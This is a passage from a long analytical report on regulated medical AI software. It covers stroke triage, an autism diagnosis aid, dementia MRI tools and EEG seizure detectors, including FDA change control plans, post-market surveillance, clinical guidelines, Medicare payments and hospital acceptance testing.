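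In *CATalyze-AI*, Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) studied two Catalan hospitals where a neurologist elsewhere assesses stroke patients by video. They compared 129 patients transferred before the hospitals introduced a triage program called Methinks with 136 transferred after. The main outcome, the time from arrival to the ambulance request, did not change, but thrombectomy started about 31 minutes sooner after arrival. The share of patients who had an angiogram at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%, so the receiving hospital repeated fewer scans. A hospital could do more angiograms without buying any AI, though the software may have prompted the increase here. Disability at 90 days was the same in both groups.

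Mann (2026), in *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers*, reports on a study of 876 patients at a large New York stroke centre. Treatment times and discharge destinations did not differ significantly between 2014–2018, before the centre had AI tools, and 2021–2024. Maria Sanmartin, who led the study, suggests that the hospital was already efficient and had little room to improve. That may be true, but the Gothenburg hospital was already faster from scan to procedure than the Houston hospitals and still saved 12 minutes. The type of patient and the way a hospital introduces the software probably matter too.

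*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* concludes that AI triage "demonstrably saves time but has not yet demonstrably saved function". It may not save time for every kind of stroke. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a prospective study in which software that flags bleeding in the brain did not shorten the time radiologists took to report.

### An autism aid that may give no answer

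Cognoa's autism aid, now called Canvas Dx, is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or doctors are concerned about their development. A parent uploads videos and answers questions in an app, a trained analyst answers questions about the videos, and the child's doctor fills in another questionnaire. An algorithm turns the answers into a number from 1 to 6 and compares it with two thresholds. The result is positive for autism if the number is above the upper threshold and negative if it is below the lower one. The device reports no result if the number is in between.

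The FDA granted Cognoa's De Novo request in June 2021. Matthew Goodwin, a behavioural scientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions concerns*, warned the company not to present this as FDA approval.

Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* reproduces the evidence for the device, which came from a prospective study at 14 US sites. A specialist at each site examined the children, and a second specialist reviewed a video of each examination. If they disagreed, a third decided the diagnosis. The doctors and parents who supplied the device's inputs did not see its results. Of the 711 children enrolled, 425 completed both the device's assessment and the specialists'. The specialists diagnosed autism in 122 of them.

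The device gave a positive or negative result for 135 of the 425 children, or 32%. Cognoa calculated all its accuracy figures from those 135:

| Measure | Children with a result | All 425 children |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children with a positive result (sensitivity) | 63 of 64 (98.4%) | 63 of 122 (51.6%) |
| Other children with a negative result (specificity) | 56 of 71 (78.9%) | 56 of 303 (18.5%) |
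| Positive results that were correct (precision) | 63 of 78 (80.8%) | The same |
| Negative results that were correct (negative predictive value) | 56 of 57 (98.2%) | The same |

Allowing "no result" raises sensitivity and specificity because the children who are hardest to classify are left out of the calculation. The predictive values don't depend on how those children are counted, and they are the right figures for a doctor who already has a result. The last column is the relevant one for a parent deciding whether the assessment is worth the trouble. About half of the autistic children and fewer than one in five of the others got a correct answer.

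The device gave no result for 290 of the 425 children, which is better than guessing, and it was wrong about only 16. But a child without a result may still have autism. Specialists diagnosed it in 58 of those 290 children (20%), compared with 29% of all the children in the study.

If only 15% of the children had been autistic and the device had performed as it did in each group, its precision would have been about 65%, the minimum Cognoa had set. The company set no target for the share of children who should get an answer, although the FDA reported in its public summary that 68% did not get one.

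The 32% share still appears in the file for the April 2025 clearance, which Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* reproduces. Cognoa named its own earlier device as the predicate and did no new clinical testing. The submission was for a plan for future changes to the model and its thresholds. The file gives an interval of 64% to 88% for the 32%, which can't be right because it excludes 32%. The figures from the original study give about 27% to 36%.

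Stroke and EEG software can also fail to give an answer, though less visibly. In the Catalan study, Methinks could not process 4% of the ordinary CT scans. Leaving such cases out of a validation raises the reported accuracy, as it did for Cognoa, but makers that do this usually don't publish a table that lets readers add the cases back in.

### Dementia software that measures MRI scans

Most dementia software measures the brain and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. NeuroQuant, which the FDA cleared in 2006, outlines structures on an MRI scan, calculates their volumes and compares them with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. These structures include the hippocampus, which is important for memory and usually shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. The FDA clears such programs as image-processing software through the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its program with an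 earlier one, called the predicate. Makers typically test the software by comparing its volumes with outlines that experts have drawn by hand, and by checking that two scans of the same person give similar results.

Both comparisons test the measurement but not whether it improves diagnosis. By definition, one healthy person in 20 has a hippocampus below the fifth percentile in size for their age. Software could outline the hippocampus perfectly and still contribute little to deciding whether a forgetful patient has Alzheimer's disease.

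Newer programs look for side effects of lecanemab and donanemab, which remove the protein amyloid from the brain. These drugs can cause swelling and small bleeds, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), so patients need repeated MRI scans during treatment. The FDA cleared icobrain aria, made by the Belgian company icometrix, in November 2024. In the company's reader study, published in *JAMA Network Open* the same year, 16 radiologists read 199 cases with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 71% to 87% for swelling and from 69% to 79% for bleeds, while specificity stayed above 80%.

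This design is more informative than testing the software alone because it measures what a doctor does with the output, but it doesn't show whether patients come to less harm. The timing can be tight, since the extra scan the FDA recommended in August 2025 falls between the second and third infusions of lecanemab, which are two weeks apart.

### How seizure detection compares

| | Seizure alerts | Stroke triage | Autism aid | Dementia MRI |
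|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Expert readers, who often disagree on borderline patterns | Neuroradiologists' reading of a visible blockage | Specialists' judgement of behaviour | Hand-drawn outlines, or expert readings for ARIA |
| Time for the decision | Minutes to hours | Minutes | Weeks or months | Weeks, or days for ARIA |
| Role of the software | Alerts staff and marks the EEG for review | Reorders work | Informs a diagnosis | Measures, or helps a reader detect |
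| Effect on care or patients | Randomised trial in newborns: more seizure hours recognised, no clear gain per baby | Randomised trial: faster treatment, no clear gain in function | Not tested in the FDA study | Readers' accuracy tested, not patients' health |

Stroke has the firmest reference standard. A blocked artery is visible on the scan, and a specialist who performs a thrombectomy sees whether there is a clot, so some false alarms are discovered within hours. EEG readers have no such check. Autism has no laboratory test either, and Cognoa's reviewers watched a video of a colleague's examination, which probably made agreement easier than if each had examined the patient separately.

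Viz.ai, like Ceribell, argued that a missed case leaves the patient no worse off. The argument is much stronger for stroke, because in the FDA's data a radiologist typically notified the specialist within an hour, whereas an EEG may go unread until the next day.

Stroke software may not remove cases from the queue. EEG software sold to let doctors skip unflagged recordings, as Cook and colleagues suggested, would go beyond what the stroke category allows, and it would need evidence on the patients whose recordings no doctor reads.

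The stroke trial was feasible partly because hospitals already record the time from arrival to thrombectomy, which counts towards their certification as stroke centres. All four hospitals in the Houston trial also sent their scans to the software from the beginning, with the alerts switched off at each hospital until it was that hospital's turn to use them. Hospitals about to install seizure software could do the same and record the time from the start of a seizure to the first drug. But status epilepticus is so rare that, at the rate Alsherbini and colleagues found, a trial would need about 18,000 recordings to collect as many cases as the 243 in Houston.

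## Changing the algorithm and monitoring it after approval

A company that sells a seizure detector can keep collecting recordings and retrain the network on them, which may make it more accurate. But retraining changes which seizures the network finds as well as how many. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 seizures and the new one finds 92. The new version may have found 8 that the old one missed and missed 6 that the old one found. If those 6 were all in young children and the 8 were all in adults, the update would make the detector worse for a children's ward, even though it finds more seizures overall.

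### Locked models

autoSCORE avoids this problem because it doesn't change between releases. According to Holberg EEG's *510(k) Summary* (2024), the model is "locked in the field", meaning that it can't learn from the recordings it analyses in hospitals. The published test results therefore continue to describe the program that doctors are using. The drawback is that a locked model repeats its mistakes until the company releases another version.

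A company may still have to file new submissions after locking its model. Holberg EEG had to file a new 510(k) for version 2.0, which has the same AI model as version 1.4, because it wanted to cover recordings longer than four hours.

Ceribell and Epitel, a Utah company that makes wireless EEG sensors, test each update before release, so their models probably also stay fixed between updates. The difference is that the FDA has already cleared their plans for the next version. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the software. Neither company's public summary describes a plan for automatic updates.

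### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a detector often could. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its 510(k). If the FDA clears the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

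Only the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. A competitor that cites Ceribell's April 2025 detector as its predicate must compare its product with that version, even if hospitals have since moved to a newer one. This keeps updates that the FDA has not reviewed out of predicate chains, but competitors may have to compare their products with outdated software. A changed version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

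The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated 18 August 2025 according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

### What a plan contains

The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, describes how the company will handle data and retrain, test and release the model. In the third, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

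The full plans are not public, but companies outline them in their 510(k) summaries. The table compares the plan for Ceribell's 2025 detector, as reproduced by Innolitics, with the plan for Epitel's event detector, which the FDA cleared in January 2024. Epitel's software marks possible seizures lasting at least 10 seconds in four-channel recordings.

| Step | Ceribell | Epitel |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | More training data and optimisation of the algorithm, to improve clinical or computing performance | More training data and optimisation of the algorithm, to improve performance |
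| Data management | In the plan, but the summary gives no details | In the plan, from collection and expert marking to storage and control, but the summary gives no details |
| Testing | An independent validation set and the original pass marks | The earlier validation set and an updated one |
| Release | A validated software update process | The update process in the user manual |
| Notice to users | Notice to customers and a revised operator manual | Notice to customers, a revised user manual and release notes on the company's website |

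The FDA's data management questions cover how the company will keep test recordings away from its developers and whether experts will set the reference standard in the same way as before. How experts set the standard matters for software that hospitals already use, because if neurologists mark new training recordings while looking at the detector's alerts, the next version will partly learn to reproduce the current version's output.

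An updated detector could perform much worse than the original and still meet the original pass marks. Ceribell's infant detector found 275 of 301 seizure episodes at the lowest alert level and made 0.204 false positives an hour. By a rough calculation, an update that found only 241 episodes and made 0.38 false positives an hour would still pass overall, even though it would miss 60 episodes instead of 26 and make nearly twice as many false alarms. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, and checking that a gain in sensitivity does not reduce specificity too much. Ceribell may have included such comparisons in its plan, but it does not mention them in the summary.

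The FDA also recommends that a company commit in the plan to recording any test failure it can't resolve and to withholding the update that failed. In its guidance, the agency asks whether the company could return devices to an earlier version.

Epitel can release planned updates "without further FDA review", as 24x7 puts it, but the FDA has already reviewed the methods, and the company must keep records of its tests. If a company releases a significant change that departs from its plan, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction.

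### Testing again on the same recordings

Expert-marked recordings are expensive, so companies have a reason to reuse them. Epitel's validation set has 50 patients and 87 seizures. The patients wore a full set of wired electrodes alongside Epitel's sensors, and experts marked the seizures on the wired recording so that they could identify any the sensors missed. The software found 75 of the 87 seizures (86.2%).

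The score on this set would be a fair estimate if Epitel tested one finished version, but too high if it tested several and released the best, because some of the best version's lead would be luck. The standard error of the score (the margin of error divided by 1.96) is 3.7 percentage points. Suppose ten new versions all had a true sensitivity of 86.2% and their scores varied independently. The best score would be about 92% on average, or 1.54 standard errors above the true value. Versions of the same network tend to miss the same seizures, so the real inflation would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, it would be about 3 percentage points instead of 6.

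Developers can also learn from the test set without training on it. If they see which seizures a version missed and add similar ones to the training data, the next version will do better on the test. After several rounds, the score partly reflects how closely the algorithm has been tuned to those 87 seizures. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. An outside organisation could hold the recordings and report only whether a version passed, or the company could limit the number of attempts.

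Epitel's use of two test sets is a good approach because the earlier set allows a direct comparison between versions on the same patients, and the updated one can show whether the improvement carries over to new patients. The updated set's value depends on how many of its patients are new, which Epitel does not specify. Ceribell promises an independent set but does not specify whether it will be the same one each time. This matters because repeated use can make a set unreliable even if it is completely separate from the training data.

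### Changes that still need a new submission

Changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA generally expects them to stay within its indications too. Epitel already had a plan for its event detector, but it filed a new 510(k) to add bedside alerts, which the FDA cleared in October 2024. The new indications, as reproduced by Innolitics, exclude intensive care units and the detection of status epilepticus, and Epitel would almost certainly need another submission to add either. Ceribell likewise needed a new 510(k) to extend its detector to infants, seven months after the FDA had cleared its first plan.

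The FDA illustrates which changes need a new submission with a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company's plan is to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. If the new version meets those conditions, the company can release it with updated labelling and a notice to users. In a second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it starts, and the company wants to claim this. That claim needs a new submission because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The same would apply to a seizure detector that learned to give advance warning.

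A plan may cover compatibility with new makes of recording equipment, but neither Ceribell nor Epitel lists this among its permitted changes. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

### Duties after the device goes on sale

In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. The FDA can order a surveillance study of certain class II devices but does not routinely require one.

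The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires more active monitoring. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan and collect data on each device throughout its life. They must write a safety update report at least every two years for class IIa software and at least every year for classes IIb and III. They must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious deterioration in health. Great Britain has had similar rules since June 2025.

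EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could upset the balance of benefit and risk. Under this rule, a manufacturer could have to report that a detector's false alarms had doubled, but only if it counts false alarms as incidents and knows how many to expect.

EU device law has no direct equivalent of section 515C. For class III software, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For classes IIa and IIb, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides whether to audit again. EU law will come closer to the American approach once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices, because the Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it and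 included it in the initial assessment.

### What 33 reports show

The FDA's *TPLC* database brings together clearances, problem reports and recalls for each type of device. As of May 2026, it listed 33 reports since 2022 under code OMB, the code for software that marks seizures and spikes. Two thirds of them came in 2024. The FDA assigns one or more problem codes to each report:

| Kind of problem | Times assigned |
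|---|---|
| Cracks and breaks | 14 |
| Other physical faults, such as unintended movement, falls and sparking | 16 |
| Problems with how people used the device | 4 |
| Software ("Application Program Problem" twice, "Computer Software Problem" once) | 3 |
| Communication or compatibility | 2 |

In 27 reports the patient had no signs or symptoms, and one report involved a cardiac arrest. The database's summary does not show whether the device contributed to the arrest. The only recall listed is by Natus in 2022.

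Most of these reports must concern equipment that shares the code, since software cannot crack. Ceribell's 2019 device, for example, combined a recorder, electrodes and detection software, and had the code OMB and three others. The list may also be incomplete, because reports about a detector could be under another code.

In Epitel's validation on 50 patients, the software made 415 false detections and missed 12 seizures. Ordinary use must produce far more errors than that, but almost none of them appear in the database.

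One reason is that the law defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or perform as intended. If a company states that its detector finds about 94% of seizure episodes, a single missed seizure is within specification. The indications also state that the software only assists a qualified reader, so hospital staff may see a missed seizure as the reader's error. False alarms are so common that staff have little reason to report one.

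Missed seizures are also hard to notice, because the patient may have had no outward signs and someone has to read the EEG later and compare it with the alerts. Even when a missed seizure is found, it is difficult to show that the delay contributed to a patient's deterioration, since patients with severe brain injuries may deteriorate for many reasons.

A short list of adverse event reports is weak evidence that an algorithm works well, because some misdiagnoses do not qualify as adverse events. Epitel nevertheless cited the absence of design-related recalls as one of its reasons for choosing Persyst 14 and Ceribell's device as predicates. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks how a company will track misdiagnoses that are not adverse events. Neither Ceribell nor Epitel explains this in its public summary.

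### Registries and periodic re-testing

Software can become less accurate without being changed if the patients, the equipment or the way staff use the device changes. This is called performance drift. A hospital might buy amplifiers with different filters, or start using a headband on more patients who are awake, whose chewing and blinking can look like seizures. A locked model can't adapt to such changes. A company with a change control plan can retrain its model, but it has to detect the drift first.

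A rise in false alarms is fairly easy to detect. At the overall rate in Ceribell's April 2025 file, 1,000 hours of recording would produce about 176 false positives, with a standard deviation of about 13 if they occurred independently. A 20% rise, to 211, would be about 2.7 standard deviations above that. Ten patients on continuous EEG produce that much recording in just over four days. False alarms cluster in certain patients, so a reliable check would take longer, but probably weeks rather than years. The expert would need to read only the alerts.

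Missed seizures are much harder to monitor. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in sensitivity from 94% to 84%, a hospital would need about 50 seizure episodes. At the rate in Ceribell's test data, that means about 250 patients, and an expert would have to read all their recordings, including those with no alerts. Detecting a similar fall for status epilepticus would take thousands of recordings.

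A registry that pooled data from many hospitals could reach those numbers. It would need to record each alert, the expert's later reading, the patient's age, the recording equipment and the software version. The version is essential when companies can update without a new submission, because two hospitals may be running different algorithms under the same product name. Researchers have used England's stroke register to compare hospitals with and without AI, but there does not seem to be a comparable register for seizure alerts. A seizure registry would also need a random sample of recordings without alerts, or it would miss the same seizures as the software.

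A hospital could do some of this monitoring itself by keeping a set of its own expert-marked recordings and running every update on them before switching, which would reveal new errors caused by the software. This would not detect drift because the patients in the set stay the same, so experts would also need to read a new sample of the hospital's consecutive recordings each year. Ceribell could do this on a larger scale by repeating its 2025 validation every year and publishing the results for each software version.

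## Clinical guidelines, payment and hospital purchasing

Clearance or a CE mark allows a company to sell a seizure detector. Doctors then decide which patients should use it, and professional bodies advise them through clinical practice guidelines and consensus recommendations. According to *AES ILAE North America Symposium* (2026), a guideline starts from a systematic review and grades the evidence behind each recommendation, while a consensus recommendation is the alternative when there is too little evidence for that. Insurers and hospitals decide separately whether the detector is worth paying for.

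### The 2021 guideline on wearable detectors

In 2021 the ILAE and the IFCN issued a joint guideline (Beniczky et al.) on wearable detectors for people with epilepsy who live at home. The main concern was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), which mostly follows tonic-clonic seizures. The guideline cites research in which people with a tonic-clonic seizure in the past year had 27 times the usual risk of SUDEP, and 67 times if they also did not share a bedroom. Patients also undercount their own seizures. In video-EEG units, they failed to notice 47% to 63% of them.

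The working group searched the literature up to October 2019 and, from 1,750 publications, kept the 28 studies described earlier. It could not pool their results because the devices differed too much. It then applied GRADE, a widely used system that rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

| | Tonic-clonic seizures | Other seizure types |
|---|---|---|
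| Best available studies | Three in phase 3 | Phase 2 only |
| Quality of the evidence on accuracy | High | Moderate |
| Recommendation | Use clinically validated devices where there are significant safety concerns, especially for people who sleep alone, if someone can reach them within five minutes | Do not use the current devices in clinical care |
| Strength | Weak (conditional) | Weak (conditional) |

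The first recommendation is weak because the high-quality evidence behind it concerns accuracy, and the working group was uncertain whether alarms lead to better outcomes. One phase 4 study suggested that a device reduced injuries, but nobody had shown that a caregiver alerted by a device can act soon enough to prevent SUDEP. Beniczky and colleagues therefore argued from the American Academy of Neurology's guideline, which says that clinicians "may advise" some patients to use night-time supervision or a remote listening device. The working group considered a seizure alarm to be much the same thing. The comparison is reasonable, but the Academy's advice was itself tentative.

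The second recommendation reflects a lack of evidence, not evidence of harm. Results for seizures without convulsions varied widely. One smartwatch detected 1 of 63 seizures with little movement, whereas a heart-rate detector caught about 90% of focal seizures, but only among patients whose heart rate responded to them.

The guideline reports a sensitivity of 90% to 96% for the three phase 3 devices, with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms a day. The 96% is less reliable than it appears because it is the median of patients' individual results for a device that senses heart rate and movement at night, and that device detected only 81% of tonic-clonic seizures overall. Fourteen of its patients had also taken part in an earlier study of the device, which Beniczky and colleagues call an important limitation.

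When seizures are rare, most alarms are false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a person has one tonic-clonic seizure a month. A device with 90% sensitivity and 0.2 false alarms a day would give about six false alarms a month and slightly less than one correct alarm. At night the three devices gave at most 0.03 false alarms a night, or about one a month, which supports the guideline's emphasis on people who sleep alone.

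Beniczky and colleagues suggested updating the guideline about every two years. No update seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the guideline is still based on a seven-year-old literature search.

### Devices and advice since 2021

EpiWatch, the Apple Watch app, detects only tonic-clonic seizures, so it fits the guideline's first recommendation if doctors accept its evidence as clinical validation. According to AHA's *The FDA Clears Apple Watch-Powered Platform for Seizure Monitoring*, EpiWatch's maker planned a limited release to refine the product with clinicians and users. The app also reminds patients to take their drugs and screens their mental health, which the guideline does not cover. Owners who charge the watch overnight have no alarm at the most dangerous time.

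Other new products fall under the second recommendation. Josephson, Beniczky and colleagues (2026), in *A call for ethical, equitable, and effective artificial intelligence to improve care*, mention EpiHunter, a headband certified in Europe that detects absence seizures (brief lapses of awareness). A company can therefore legally sell a type of device that the current guideline advises against. Epitel's wireless sensors record EEG at home and mark possible non-convulsive seizures, but Shahrizaila and Brinkmann (2026), in *From promise to practice*, describe the independent evidence on them as limited.

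The American Epilepsy Society's *Position Statement on Noninvasive Seizure Detection/Alerting Devices* (June 2026), issued jointly with two patient organisations, the Epilepsy Foundation and the Danny Did Foundation, supports validated devices as part of individual safety planning. Like the guideline, it finds their performance strongest for tonic-clonic seizures, but it does not grade the evidence. It warns that although false alarms are fewer during sleep, nobody has fully measured sensitivity in each sleep stage. Deep sleep suppresses the skin's electrical activity and dreaming sleep slackens the muscles, which changes two of the signals that wearables rely on. Researchers have also not tested the devices adequately in people of colour.

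The three organisations want insurers to cover the devices as medically necessary for people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, but they acknowledge that there is too little evidence that the devices prevent SUDEP or other serious harm. The case for coverage therefore depends on faster help, less anxiety for caregivers and more accurate seizure counts. An insurer may not accept that these benefits make a device medically necessary.

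### How accurate a wearable has to be

The guideline makes one recommendation for each seizure type, although people use detectors for different purposes. Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues simulated five of these purposes in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors*. They generated artificial seizure histories and ran them through hypothetical detectors with sensitivities from 0% to 100% and up to two false alarms a day.

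| Purpose | Accuracy needed in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Measuring seizures in drug trials | Many wearables were good enough, but implants were better, and inaccurate wearables slightly changed which patients enrolled |
| Adjusting drugs in the clinic | A wide range of sensitivities and false alarm rates gave similar results |
| Preventing injury | High sensitivity; false alarms made little difference |
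| Preventing SUDEP | The same |
| Treating clusters of seizures | The same |

A device too inaccurate to serve as an alarm could therefore still help a doctor adjust a patient's drugs. The finding that false alarms matter little for safety needs more caution, because it holds only if caregivers keep responding to alarms as they did at first. Two false alarms a day is 730 a year, and a parent who has got up for hundreds of them may turn the device off or stop responding.

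### Professional bodies on AI reading of EEG

*IFCN position statement* (Husain, Beniczky and colleagues, April 2026) says AI should support clinical expertise without replacing it. It calls for diverse training data, transparency about how the software reaches its interpretations, and continuous monitoring after installation. It also says models that work without expert supervision must meet especially strict standards of accuracy and safety. These models would include bedside seizure alerts at hours when no expert is on duty.

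Josephson and colleagues set out the ILAE's view in a report for two of its groups. They stress that few AI tools for epilepsy progress to external validation, and that accuracy usually falls when independent researchers test a tool on new patients. The one exception they allow is a model meant for a single hospital, which may not need to work elsewhere as long as it keeps learning from that hospital's patients. The commercial detectors described earlier do not seem to learn in this way.

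Josephson and colleagues found only one AI algorithm for epilepsy that had been tested in a randomised trial, a program that searches medical records for patients who might benefit from surgery. They updated the search to October 2025 and found no others. Their count leaves out the ANSeR trial in newborns, perhaps because most seizures in newborns come from acute illness rather than epilepsy. Including ANSeR would bring the total to two, which is still few.

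They also suggest that simpler models whose reasoning doctors can follow may be preferable, even if they are somewhat less accurate. The argument is strong for software that predicts whether a drug will work, because the doctor has no quick way to check the prediction. It is weaker for seizure detection, where a reader can check the marked stretch of EEG directly, so accuracy on the hospital's own patients matters more than an explanation.

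These documents are not fully independent of one another or of the products. Beniczky co-wrote the wearables guideline, the ILAE report and the IFCN statement, and also worked on SCORE-AI, which the ILAE report presents as a notable example. The report also describes SCORE-AI and EpiWatch as FDA-approved, but both are FDA-cleared.

The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society does not seem to have published a position on AI. The review *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus* treats AI as an aid to expert reading and recommends that staff consider the electrodes used, the signal quality and the patient's condition when interpreting its output.

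### What Medicare pays

Medicare pays American hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A hospital that buys a new monitor normally has to cover the cost from that sum. The new technology add-on payment is a temporary exception. To qualify, a product must be new (usually within two to three years of reaching the market), have a high cost relative to the usual payment, and offer a substantial clinical improvement over existing technology.

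According to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), the hospital's add-on payment is 65% of the cost of the technology or 65% of the amount by which the cost of the whole case exceeds the standard payment, whichever is smaller. Ceribell's add-on for diagnosing status epilepticus is up to $913.90, which implies a cost of about $1,406 per case. If the standard payment is $20,000 and the case costs the hospital $20,800, the excess is $800 and the add-on is $520. If the case costs less than $20,000, the hospital gets no add-on. The payment excludes capital costs, so it probably suits a product with a charge for each patient better than a review program that a hospital buys once.

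Medicare's criteria are separate from the FDA's. Medicare can consider a diagnostic product a substantial improvement if it detects a condition earlier than existing methods and evidence shows that earlier detection affects how doctors manage the patient. A company could meet that standard with a study of treatment decisions, without showing that patients live longer or recover better. Rapid EEG already has some evidence of this kind.

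Until now, products with the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is for promising devices for serious conditions, have not had to show substantial improvement to qualify for CMS's new technology payments. NS Medical Devices reports that Ceribell's status epilepticus software had the designation. Starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, CMS will require every applicant to show substantial improvement, according to Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*. The change should give makers of seizure software a reason to run the studies of treatment and outcomes that are mostly missing.

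For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed ending the add-on payment for the status epilepticus software because Ceribell had applied for an add-on for a related delirium monitor that uses the same procedure code, XX20X89. Hospitals put such codes on their claims to identify new technologies. Ceribell (2026) announced in August that the delirium monitor would receive up to $2,171 per eligible case from 1 October, and did not mention the older payment. Because the products share a code, a claim does not show whether the hospital was looking for seizures or delirium.

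The new payment could also lower the precision of the seizure alerts. Delirium and seizure monitoring use the same headband and recorder, and hospitals may start monitoring many patients for delirium who are unlikely to be having seizures.

### Assessment by NICE

In England, NICE's draft of June 2026 covers only software that helps diagnose epilepsy from an EEG, so it does not address whether hospitals should buy bedside seizure alerts. NICE also asks about staff time and failed analyses, neither of which is a condition of a CE mark.

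*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, a plan for using more technology, proposes that AI screen EEGs so that patients can have their first one in the community, with experts reading the recordings that need it. It describes SCORE-AI and a similar program, SpikeNet, as particularly good at recognising EEGs without spikes. The proposal needs evidence on the patients whom the software would clear. At the Walton Centre, Persyst's default setting would have missed 10 of the 53 patients with spikes, and other programs might do better or worse on the same recordings. Under the IFCN's position, software that clears patients without an expert would also have to meet the strictest standards.

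### A hospital's own acceptance test

Regulatory clearance, guidelines and payment do not establish whether a detector works on a particular hospital's patients and equipment. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, who both worked on the IFCN statement, recommend rigorous testing when a hospital first installs AI software and regularly afterwards. A hospital could do this testing in six steps.

The hospital first compares the indications for use with a list of everyone who had an EEG there in the past year. The indications for Epitel's bedside alerts exclude intensive care, for example, and autoSCORE does not detect seizures. If a fifth of the patients fall outside the indications, the hospital needs another arrangement for them, and staff need a quick way to identify them. This comparison costs almost nothing and may rule out a product before anyone installs it.

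The second step is to check that the software is compatible with the hospital's amplifiers and review program. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann note that software that works well on a few files can still be hard to run across a whole hospital. A central server has to process every recording before the expert opens it, and someone has to restart the software when it fails. The hospital should also check that staff can tell "no seizures found" from "recording not analysed", since both may look like an empty list.

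The next step is a silent run, in which the software analyses recordings but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. Stored recordings from consecutive patients are the safest start, because specialists have already read them. Experts who haven't seen the software's marks then provide the reference reading. A live silent run should follow, because only live use shows how long alerts take to arrive and how often the connection drops. Before it starts, the hospital must decide who will check the hidden output, or a patient could go untreated for a seizure that the software had marked.

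A consecutive sample measures false alarms well but sensitivity poorly. If 18 of 300 patients had seizures and the software found 17, its sensitivity would be 94%, with an exact 95% interval from 73% to almost 100%. The hospital can narrow this interval by adding archived recordings with known seizures. If the software detected seizures in 47 of 50 patients with seizures, the interval would be 83% to 99%. The hospital should leave the added recordings out when it calculates precision.

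Dan and colleagues offer the SzCORE platform to clinical centres that want to test detectors on their own data. A hospital considering a commercial detector will probably have to run the detector itself, but it can then score the results with SzCORE's open software.

The fourth step is to choose a threshold, and the staff time available to check alerts is a good starting point. A unit that monitors eight patients and has an hour a day to check alerts, at five minutes each, can handle 12 alerts a day, or about 0.06 an hour for each patient. In Ceribell's 2025 file, the software made 0.18 false positives an hour at the lowest alert level, which would take nearly three hours a day to check, and 0.04 at the highest, which would take less than 40 minutes. The unit should make this calculation with the rates from its own silent run. If the only threshold that staff can keep up with misses too many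 seizures, the hospital needs more staff or a different product. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann consider it impractical to adjust the settings for each patient, so the threshold has to suit the whole unit.

The hospital then decides, for each shift, who receives alerts, who reads the EEG, how long each person has, and what staff may do before the reading arrives. The American Epilepsy Society similarly advises families who use wearables to agree in advance who will respond to an alarm and how, and to review the arrangement after a trial period. Doctors remain accountable for their decisions whether or not they use AI. The law is unclear on when it is reasonable to overrule the software, as Shahrizaila and Brinkmann note, but a written protocol at least records what the hospital considered reasonable.

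They also recommend a system for reporting the software's errors and near misses, modelled on the reporting of drug side effects. It could record the everyday errors missing from the FDA's database.

The last step is to retest the software after every update on the hospital's own set of marked recordings. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann would also compare its output with manual reading, frequently at first, and track how long doctors and technologists spend on each EEG. If that time rises, the software is adding work even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Trainees need to read some recordings without the software, because they may otherwise learn its mistakes. The hospital should write these conditions into the purchase contract, including advance notice of each update and the right to return to the previous version, since it will have less influence over the supplier after paying.
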